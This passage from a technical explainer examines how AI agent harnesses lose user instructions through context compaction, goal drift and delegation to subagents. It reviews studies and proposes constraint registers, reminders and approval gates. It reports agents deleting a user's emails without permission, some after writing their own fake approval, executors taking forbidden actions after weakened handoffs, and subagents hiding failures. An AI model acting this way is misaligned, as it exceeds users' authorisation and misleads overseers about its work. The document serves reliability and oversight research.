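These losses occurred even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. A human annotator who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with Sonnet 5. When they disagreed, Sonnet 5 had usually counted a rule as present and the annotator had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

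The average probably overstates how fast any single model loses rules. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The later summaries therefore come mostly from the models that drop more rules, and some of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 is due to the change in which models are being averaged.

The same researchers then examined 44 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge model checked whether the next summary kept each one. It rated 81% as preserved, while a second judge from a different model family rated 75.5% as preserved.

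How often summaries dropped a constraint depended strongly on its type. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. In the refunds request, R7 is a process instruction and R6 is a scope exclusion, so a summary would be about six times as likely to drop either one as to drop the CSV download, which is a feature requirement.

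### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two headline figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always keep. Wang and colleagues tested only side constraints.

That explains part of the gap. Even counting only process instructions and scope exclusions, the SWE-chat summaries kept about 64%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the models. Most of Wang and colleagues' compactors were small open-weight models or simple text-cutting methods. On ProgramBench, with the same three rules and the same prompt, the average summary by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules and the average by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%, a wider gap than the one between the two studies.

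The conversation histories also differed. In SWE-chat, people gave instructions about work in progress, and an agent could repeat or act on them before the compaction. Most of the inserted constraints appeared once, at the start of the conversation, and often had nothing to do with the rest of it.

Finally, the judges used different standards. Wang and colleagues' test required the summary to state the constraint as an instruction, while the SWE-chat analysis also accepted a summary that clearly implied it. A summary ending "next: send the draft to the user" might meet the SWE-chat standard but not the one in Wang and colleagues' test.

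Neither number is a general survival rate for user instructions, so anyone running an agent team would need to measure that rate with their own model, prompt and history length. The SWE-chat figure for process instructions, a loss of about one in three at a single compaction, is the closest match for a rule like R7.

### Why task scores don't reveal the loss

A team that tracks only its success rate may never notice any of this. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction starts from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, a benchmark that asks agents to replicate machine-learning research.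 It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

Benchmarks like these have a fixed goal, and the agent's progress stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary drops by rereading its own files. But the anti-cheating rules aren't in those files, and they don't affect the score.

When the researchers gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero, scores fell as the number of compactions rose. Runs without compaction scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below. Scores without this penalty hardly changed. But runs with many compactions are also long, which gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule whether or not the rule is still in its context.

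### Whether a lost rule leads to a broken one

Wang and colleagues tested this with an email inbox. Their experiment follows an incident from February 2026, when Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete emails from her inbox.

The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The researchers resumed the agent five times from each of 20 such points, using a slightly different message each time, such as "Keep going", for 100 sessions in total. None of the messages authorised a deletion.

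The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the researchers repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The agent broke the constraint by deleting something in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped it, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because each group of five sessions shared a summary and only five of the 20 summaries kept the constraint.

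The effect of the reminder is better evidence because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes, and only the reminder differed. So for this model and task, the missing instruction caused a good share of the deletions.

In some of the 13 remaining sessions, the agent wrote something that looked like the user's approval and acted on it, or asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same step. Compaction can also change the goal. One summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. If a reminder follows such a summary, the agent sees both the reminder and the wrong goal.

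The evidence from longer runs is much less clear. On the two main ProgramBench tasks, 10 of the 12 rule-breaking runs by Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before the first compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps, so compaction can't have caused those violations. By contrast, only one of the two GPT models' 21 rule-breaking runs broke a rule before the first compaction, and 15 began breaking a rule after a summary had dropped it. But these models' summaries dropped most rules most of the time, so a violation at a random moment would usually have followed such a summary anyway.

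Salle and colleagues took the runs in which the agent had broken no rules before the first compaction, and compared the rules that compaction dropped with those it kept. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that could also be due to chance. Another 24 dropped constraints never came up again, as might happen with R6. Among process instructions, the category R7 belongs to, agents violated 4 of 7 dropped ones and 3 of 19 preserved ones, but seven cases are too few to establish anything.

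If the refunds page goes live without a draft and R7 is missing from the last summary, the omission is a plausible but unproven cause. An investigator would also need to check whether the agent had ignored instructions before the compaction, and whether it publishes without asking when R7 is still in its context.

### Keeping a separate register of constraints

Wang and colleagues propose storing side constraints where compaction can't reach them. After each user message, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B in their tests) looks for instructions that should continue to apply. It writes each one as a single sentence, with a short quotation as evidence, and adds it to a register unless an equivalent entry is already there. After compaction, the agent's context is

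*C*(*H*) ⊕ *S*

where *H* is the history, *C*(*H*) is its summary, *S* is the register, and ⊕ means placing one text after the other. Neither the main model nor the summarising prompt has to change.

To measure compliance, the researchers asked the model a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the constraint. The last column shows compliance when they placed the constraint directly before the question, which is about the best the model can do.

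| Setting | Constraint in summary | Constraint in register | Compliance, summary only | Compliance with register | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

A model that has never seen the constraint still picks the obedient answer about half the time, so most of the 54% can't be credited to the summary. The researchers correct for this by dividing the improvement over that baseline by the largest possible improvement. In the tool-use setting, where the baseline is 46.1%, the summary alone scores (54.4 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or 16%. With the register, the score is 96%.

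Part of that gain comes from storing the constraint, and part comes from moving it to the end, close to the question. When the full history was in place but the constraint was still at the top, compliance was only between 59% and 71%. Restating the goal during a run addresses this weakness.

A register also retained more constraints than an improved prompt did. An added instruction in the Anthropic prompt to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention on chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. Both are well short of the register's 90.3%.

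The test was easier than the refunds request, however, because each inserted constraint began with "For the rest of this session", which marked it as a standing rule. The small model is instructed to keep a rule only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and to ignore instructions about the current task. Under those instructions, it could easily leave out "Show me a draft before you publish". The small model also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a style guide that the agent opens with a tool. The update procedure only adds entries, so if the user later says that small fixes can go live without a draft, the register will contain two conflicting rules unless something else removes the first.

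For the refunds page, the checklist can preserve most of the user's instructions through compaction. The harness can attach checklist items R1 to R7 and the saved original request to the end of every new summary, which takes a few hundred tokens. It then needs a register only for what the user adds or changes during the run. A new instruction should replace the item it contradicts.

The harness should insert the user's instructions itself rather than leave the agent to look them up. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and gave its location in the summary, but task scores were no better than with an ordinary summary. They didn't test whether this keeps rules from being lost, but an agent with no sign that a rule existed has little reason to search for it.

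Existing tools offer partial protection. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, most content loaded at startup reloads automatically after compaction, so a standing instruction is safer in a project's instruction file than in a chat message. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a way to keep recent turns word for word, which protects the latest corrections but not a request at the start of a long run. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts compaction by default when the context window is 90% full. UK AISI's *Compaction* page also describes a setting that warns the model beforehand to save what it needs to memory, though the model must still recognise R7 as worth saving.

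The 13 inbox sessions with a reminder showed that text alone can't guarantee compliance. The email tool in that experiment carried out every deletion request without a separate approval step. A harness can block the publishing tool until the user has approved a draft, whatever the latest summary contains.

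## Restating the goal during a long run

An instruction can lose its effect while it is still in the context window. Suppose the refunds orchestrator never comes near compaction. The user's message is at the top of its context, followed by a database schema, three briefs, several hundred lines of query output and many attempts to fix a stylesheet. When the page finally displays correctly, publishing it looks like the obvious next step, and the orchestrator does so without showing anyone a draft.

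Information can remain in an agent's context but no longer reliably affect what the agent does next. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral state decay" in *Remember When It Matters*. A related term, goal drift, refers to an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. The usual remedy is to restate the request, or the part that matters now, in the recent part of the context. How well that works depends on why the instruction lost its effect.

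### Why an instruction in plain view stops working

The simplest explanation is the distance between the instruction and the question. In Wang and colleagues' compaction experiments, models obeyed a constraint far less reliably when it was at the top of a full history than when it came directly before the question.

As an instruction gets further back in the context, newer material usually competes with it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tried to separate the effects of distance and competition. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session after reading a file with eight formatting rules. In one version, the harness also loaded descriptions of 20 cloud tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Two of the models also ran a version with filler descriptions of similar length and structure. For those two,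 the cloud content accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra rule-breaking, so the subject of the added text mattered more than its length.

Compliance fell most for rules that ban something. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with rule-by-rule data showed the same pattern, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed almost every rule. This may be partly because models copy their earlier replies, and a reply can show them an incident number to include but not a ban to follow. R6, the rule against changing the database schema, is also a ban.

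A third cause is that the model keeps an early assumption. Laban and Hayashi (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models often propose a complete answer before they have all the details, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on that answer even after the user supplies the facts. If the query subagent has already written a query that assumes "monthly" means the month of sale, it may keep building on that query even after a correction.

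Agents imitate their own earlier behaviour. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents a history of an earlier task, written by the researchers. After their first write, agents read the saved record back to confirm it in 84% of runs if the history included that step, but in only 17% if the history ended with an announcement that the job was done. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes the same habit in Manus, a commercial agent that he helped build. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because they fill its context.

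A reminder at the end of the context puts the instruction close to the model's next output and makes the model more likely to follow it despite other recent material. But the wrong assumption and the repeated behaviour remain in the context.

### Recaps and repetition in conversations

Laban and Hayashi measured this in simulated chats. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into small pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added one detail. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user says only in later turns how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. A second model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

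Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across turns than when the model received it all at once. Even two turns lowered scores. The models' best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, so most of the drop came from unreliability.

They then tried two forms of restatement with two of the models on four of the tasks. One added a final turn that repeated all the pieces, and the other repeated all earlier pieces at every turn.

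| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o, while repetition at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and Hayashi summarize the gain from repetition as 15% to 20%, which fits only GPT-4o. The recap had the advantage of giving the model one more attempt at the answer. Laban and Hayashi call the recap unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn of a conversation will be the last. That objection is weaker for an agent team, whose harness can insert a recap just before the merge or before publication.

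The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows. The recap contains the same list that scored 84.4 and 90.9 in a fresh conversation, but it scored 18 and 14 points lower after a conversation that had gone wrong. The earlier turns still lowered the scores after the model had all the information it needed. If a subagent has built on a wrong guess, a new session with a complete brief may therefore work better than a reminder in the old one.

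These models did not have the full instruction at the start, so the test is more like a task where the user adds requirements along the way than like the refunds request, which was complete from the start.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) retested both remedies with models that look up documents before answering. They split 750 questions the same way and scored the answers by their overlap with a reference answer. The results across three models and seven retrieval systems fell into two groups.

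| Retrieval system | Loss recovered by a final recap | Loss recovered by repetition at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts names or keywords from the question first (three systems) | 92–123% | 94–117% |
| Searches with the question's text or a numerical encoding of it (four systems) | 7–39% | 38–49% for three; the fourth did worse than without repetition |

A figure above 100% means that the restated version scored higher than the original question. The groups differ because the restated text also serves as the search query. A chatty list of clues makes a poor query for a system that depends on wording, but a system that first extracts the names is largely unaffected. So restating can recover nearly all of the loss if the system reading the restatement can use it. The three systems that recovered fully also lost much less to begin with, averaging between 4 and 7 points across all ten models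 in the study, compared with more than 30 for Laban and Hayashi's two.

Retrieval explains only part of the loss. When Handa and Azad compared pairs of runs in which both the single question and the split version had found every supporting document, the split version still scored 62.1, against 73.7 for the single question.

### Goal drift in agents

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, set a goal such as maximising profit or minimising emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal but never ordered them to change. The main drift score is the share of the budget put into suitable stocks in a run without this pressure, minus the share put in under pressure. If the share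 drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the goal was plainly worded. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, as a means to its original goal, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the opposite goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones.

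To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance alone explains little of it. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random text. Drift grew with the number of meaningless replies, which is consistent with the agents copying a pattern. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

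Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. Then they had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps off the goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.

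The effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered from the same kind of history. The takeover test in the stock market used a single GPT-4o mini run, so it shows that inherited drift can happen but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

Neither study tested restating the goal during a run. The closest test by Arike and colleagues used a stronger system prompt, which told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should spend the whole budget on it and ignore emissions. This greatly reduced drift under pressure but was not enough when agents had to change course after a detour. It also added new information at the start rather than repeating old information later. Menon and colleagues tested a system prompt that spelled out that the budget included stocks the agent already held.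 It helped GPT-5-mini a lot and most other models little or not at all.

Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal by editing the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. So if a user changes a requirement halfway through, correcting it at the top of the context may not be enough. The harness should also add the change at the end of the context, where the agent will recognize it as new.

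Some of the drifting models still had the correct goal after the detour. They invested new money correctly but failed to sell what they already held. Repeating "maximise profit" would probably have helped them little, and a reminder about the old holdings might have helped more. Similarly, telling an orchestrator again that it is building a refunds page does little if it already has that goal. It needs a reminder that R3 also applies to the CSV file.

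### To-do lists, timely reminders and stored goals

Manus restates the goal with a to-do list. At the start of a complex task, the agent writes a file of steps, then rewrites it as it completes them, which repeatedly puts the current plan at the end of the context. Ji says a typical task takes about 50 tool calls, long enough for the agent to drift off topic, but gives no measurement of how much the list helps.

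Constantly rewriting the list used about 30% of the tokens in earlier versions of Manus, according to Philipp Schmid's *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2*. Schmid recommends a separate planning agent whose plan enters the context only when needed.

A to-do list also records steps, and some requirements aren't steps. "Build the export" gets ticked off when the file downloads, whether or not it contains test accounts, and "don't change the database schema" never becomes a task. The orchestrator can fix this by writing the relevant checklist items under each step, such as R3 and R5 under the export.

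Price is another reason to put reminders at the end. Model providers charge less for text they have already processed, as long as everything before it is unchanged. In Ji's 2025 example, a million repeated input tokens cost $0.30 with Claude Sonnet and a million new ones cost $3. An edit near the top means paying the full rate for everything after it, but when a reminder is added at the end, the earlier text still gets the lower rate.

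Other harnesses wait for an event before sending a reminder. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that sends a short reminder when, for example, the agent declares the work complete with an item still open. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens on instructions that don't currently apply. The harness sends reminders as user messages because the agent complied with them noticeably more than with system messages in early trials, though the paper gives no figures. The system in *OPRD* (2026) sends a reminder just before an action, or after a tool result that reveals a failure or work outside the agreed scope, but only if a candidate reminder passes its checks.

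Event-based reminders may not appear when an agent drifts from its goal, because drift may not produce an event that triggers them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible. For the refunds page, tying the R7 reminder to the publishing tool is safer, because the reminder then appears whether or not anything looks wrong.

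A third design keeps the goal outside the working context and brings it back at every stage. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) derives each new subtask from the original goal and a separate progress record, updated only with facts checked in the environment. An agent that drifts from the goal during one subtask therefore doesn't define the next one. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), removing only the stored commitment made an agent abandon its own plan at nearly every step. But the agent completed no tasks in that experiment, so the result is weak evidence that a stored goal helps to finish the work.

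### What reminders changed in tool-using agents

The best measurement of this in working agents comes from Wu and colleagues at Meta. In their setup, a second model, the memory agent, runs beside the one doing the work. At fixed intervals it reads the task description and the latest steps, then updates a store of requirements, facts about the environment, and attempts that failed or succeeded. It then decides whether to send the working agent a short reminder, which appears only in that agent's next call.

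With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service under fixed rules. When Opus 4.6 also performed the tasks, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 points. Some of Sonnet's larger gain may therefore come from using a memory agent that is a stronger model than Sonnet.

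Choosing when to send a reminder worked better than sending one every time, showing the working agent the whole store, or giving it general advice from a second model. This is a good argument against pasting the full request into every turn. But the gains can't all be credited to restating the goal, because many of the possible reminders concern a failed command or a diagnosis that the user never mentioned.

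There is less evidence on restating rules alone. Gamage reports that repeating the rules restores compliance if it happens before the turn at which a model breaks a rule half the time. For the ban on bullet points, that was about turn 11 for Mistral Large 3 and turn 7 for Qwen 3.5, so an interval that suits one model could be too long for another. The other direct test in an agent is the inbox experiment, where a reminder after compaction more than halved the number of sessions with deletions.

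*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied the effect of repeating the rules in a simpler setting, without tools or a real conversation. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed up to 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record and report any code it had seen before. When the rules appeared word for word before every record, all 12 runs made a mistake in spotting duplicates within the first 25 steps. No run without the repetition did so that early.

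Serval added a block of irrelevant text before every record, which made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. When a short statement of the correct count came just before each record, no run lost count. With neutral text of the same length instead, 19 runs failed. A single correction was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one after their first error, only four stayed correct to the end, and in five the model continued from its own wrong number even though it had just read the correction.

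The correct count came from software that already had it, but a real harness won't always have the information it needs. It can track whether the user has approved a draft, but it can't report whether the page has "the same colours as the sales page" until something checks.

### The user's words or a paraphrase

None of these experiments compared repeating a goal verbatim with paraphrasing it during a run, so the evidence on wording is indirect. It comes from studies of conversations that compared an original instruction with a reworded version given in one message. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, models given the reworded version averaged 95.1% of their original score, and the three weakest models scored between 86% and 92% of theirs. In Handa and Azad's tests, switching to the reworded version lowered scores from 23.0 to 20.5 without retrieval, and by 1.4 to 11.7 points with retrieval, depending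 on the system.

People had checked those rewordings for omissions, but nobody checks the paraphrase an agent writes into its own to-do list at step 30. By step 50, the agent may be paraphrasing its paraphrase. "Leave out test accounts" can turn into "filter test accounts in the query" and then into "query filter: done", which no longer covers the export. OPRD avoids this for its hard rules by copying their text directly from the rubric.

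But Serval's result is a warning against repeating everything verbatim, and Wu and colleagues' favours short reminders at chosen moments. The two can be combined if the harness quotes only the item that applies now and adds the current state in plain words. When the orchestrator calls the publishing tool, the reminder might read:

> The user wrote: "show me a draft before you publish". There is no record that the user has seen a draft.

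The first sentence comes from the saved request. The second must come from the harness's log of messages to the user, because an agent that has drifted may have wrongly written "draft approved" in its to-do list.

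## Passing the request on when work changes hands

An agent sees a reminder only if it is in that agent's context. The refunds orchestrator may have all seven checklist items in its context and still send the export subagent a brief that doesn't mention test accounts. The subagent can't notice the omission because it has nothing to compare the brief with.

### What a subagent can see

Besides the brief, files and tools, an orchestrator can give a subagent background notes. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of proof-writing agents in which these notes can include a style guide or a list of statements already known to be false. Some tools also offer a second kind of subagent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide to Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits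 everything from its parent.

Shared files can contain information missing from the brief. The export subagent could open the finished query, find the filter for test accounts, and guess that the same rule applies to its own file, but its brief gives it no reason to look.

A requirement can fail at a handoff if the brief leaves it out, states it too weakly to prevent a violation, or delivers it after the subagent has done the work it applies to.

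### Requirements the brief leaves out

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) precisely counts one kind of omission. In this benchmark, a model interviews a simulated business user and then builds a working agent for them, such as one that reviews documents for policy violations. In the paper's harness, an orchestrator conducts the interview and a coding subagent writes the program. The subagent sees only what the orchestrator types into two text fields, and each call starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remain.

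The orchestrator's instructions state that the finished program receives documents in a fixed format, with the contents under the name `file_data`. But in one build with Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator told the subagent only that files were optional and that the document text was whatever was in the input. The subagent's code looked for the contents under `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the program never read the document it had to review. That build scored 0.37. A sibling build, whose orchestrator had told the subagent to decode the "file data", scored 0.50.

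A field name suits this kind of audit because a text either contains it or doesn't. Across 292 builds by seven models, the orchestrator had the name but never passed it on in 29 (9.9%). Of these, 24 were in the compliance review task, four in a slide-making task and one in a task about customer calls. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this concentration to the compliance task's specification, which has no separate section on the format. On that task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44. The lost name probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost it more often and would have scored lower anyway. Among builds that required reading attachments, GPT-OSS-120B lost the name in 8 of 18, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 18 each, and Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in none.

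The researchers call 9.9% a lower bound because the audit classified a failure as the subagent's coding error if the orchestrator passed the name on only after the subagent had written the code. At most eight failures were in that class, so the rule can't have hidden many losses. Many more losses may involve details the audit couldn't search for, such as business rules, the user's answers in the interview, and test conditions. R3 is one such loss. The rate also looks small because the denominator includes three tasks, out of seven, that had no field names to check. Among the 126 builds that had to read attachments, the rate was 23%.

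Three of the models also ran in harnesses where the agent that read the specification file also wrote the code. In all 54 of those builds, the agent read the attachments. The harnesses differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that the handoff caused the losses.

Sometimes the brief names the job but omits the material needed to do it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, each with only the tools for its own role. In a common failure, one agent asked the knowledge-base specialist to create or update an article but didn't include the text. In one case, the specialist asked for the text, but the first agent's process ended without supplying it.

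The specialist passed 64% of its assignments when it received the user's instruction directly and 46% when another agent had started the work. The tasks differed between the two groups, so the handoffs may not account for the whole gap. But Yu and colleagues found that many of the downstream failures began with an earlier agent that left out instructions, named the wrong record or never made the handoff. In one run with Qwen3.5-122B, the agent sent the required email and created the calendar event, then tried to update the knowledge base itself instead of handing it off, although only the specialist had the tools for that.

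### Requirements that lose their force

Suppose a company wants to send a vendor summary to an outside party, and its policy requires a security review first. One agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff that follows describes the approval as a formality that can come later and isn't a reason to miss the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

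This example comes from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of such weakening. Each task had a goal, an unresolved restriction and a fixed list of possible actions, some of them forbidden. A reviewer with full information identified the restriction. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor used the handoff to choose an action without seeing the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the restriction correctly in every run, so any loss happened afterwards.

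The researchers tested five ways in which a handoff can transform a restriction:

- Compression shortens it in a summary.
- Plan assimilation puts a plan or deadline first, so that a reason to stop looks like a small change to work already under way.
- Convergence surrounds it with agreement or repeated assurances that the risk is low.
- Ownership deferral leaves the unresolved approval to the next agent.
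- Precedent substitution cites a similar earlier case as though it settled the present one.

Each had a matched control that used the same tasks and models but carried the restriction forward directly. A handoff counted as preserving the restriction if it still made the action depend on resolving the problem. It counted as deactivating the restriction if it turned the restriction into a caveat, deferred it, or left out either the restriction or the details needed to act on it. The table shows the main variants.

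| How the handoff treated the restriction | Preserved | Deactivated | Forbidden action followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly (all controls) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised over several steps | 2.8% | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised in a form that keeps its fields | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Placed after a deadline | 65.8% | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Placed after an existing plan | 33.3% | 65.3% | 29.2% |
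| Surrounded by apparent consensus | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 23.6% | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left to the next agent | 23.3% | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compared with an earlier case | 61.7% | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The number of restrictions a handoff damages doesn't predict how often forbidden actions follow. Summarising over several steps deactivated nearly every restriction, yet forbidden actions followed about half as often as when the handoff left the approval to the next agent. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened 25% of restrictions and no forbidden action followed, so a team that watches only for forbidden actions would think those handoffs were sound.

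Sun, Wang and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by restoring four details: the instruction to stop, the condition still to be met, who could lift the restriction, and what the agent could do meanwhile. They ran each handoff through two executor setups. With the repair, the share of runs in which executors took a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero, and the share in which they recognised the restriction rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

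The instruction to stop accounted for most of the effect. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only that instruction cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition cut them to 73.4%. For R7, this suggests that writing "don't publish" in a brief would be much more effective than writing "the user hasn't seen a draft".

Telling the executor to check for authorization before acting also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%. But the handoffs stayed as damaged as before, so any later agent that relied on them without the same instruction would have the same problem.

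These rates don't show how often ordinary orchestrators weaken a rule. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers designed each condition to apply a particular pressure. The executors were also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let its caveats stop them, which made a forbidden action likely once a restriction had become a caveat. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning took one in 58.3% of runs. The contrast with the controls is better supported, because when five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how they were produced, the majority verdict agreed with the original scoring 93% of the time.

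### Requirements that arrive too late

In the study by Yu and colleagues, one agent asked a testing agent to edit a file on a branch (a separate working copy of the code) that the first agent had not yet created. The edit failed. The first agent later created the branch but never repeated the request. In another case, a developer agent wrote a checklist file and then asked the testing agent to create the same file, which failed because the file already existed.

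The first message to a subagent should include any constraints that forbid something, because sending a constraint late can do more harm than sending a file late. If the query subagent receives R6 only after it has added a column to the database, removing the column may not undo the effect on other teams' reports.

Users also change their minds during a run. If the refunds user asks to leave out staff purchases too, the orchestrator has to update R3, send the new wording to the export subagent while it is still working, and reopen the query that has already finished. If it updated only its own checklist, the query and the export would still follow the old rule.

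### Failures that never reach the orchestrator

Information can also get lost when a subagent reports back. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of simple factual questions, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, an orchestrator could send each question to a search subagent running on the same model, but the orchestrator received only the subagent's final answer.

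Some websites refused access. A single agent could see the refusal and try another source, and it still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. The teams answered 52% to 54% correctly. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, but the site blocked the subagent, and the subagent didn't report this. The orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block. The affected questions weren't identical across setups, so hidden failures may explain only part of the difference.

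The obvious remedy is to have subagents report what failed. Stojanovska and colleagues tried this on questions about economic growth, with mixed results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.51 when delegation was optional and from 0.35 to 0.44 when it was compulsory, still far below the single agent's 0.89. In the same two conditions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.62 and from 0.73 to 0.64. They asked only for inaccessible pages and their addresses. The orchestrator also has to use the report, and some models may treat it as irrelevant.

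The instruction is still worth including for work like the refunds page, because without it the subagent can report "export complete" after skipping the managers-only limit. But the evidence gives no reason to expect the instruction to solve the problem by itself.

### The whole request or only the relevant part

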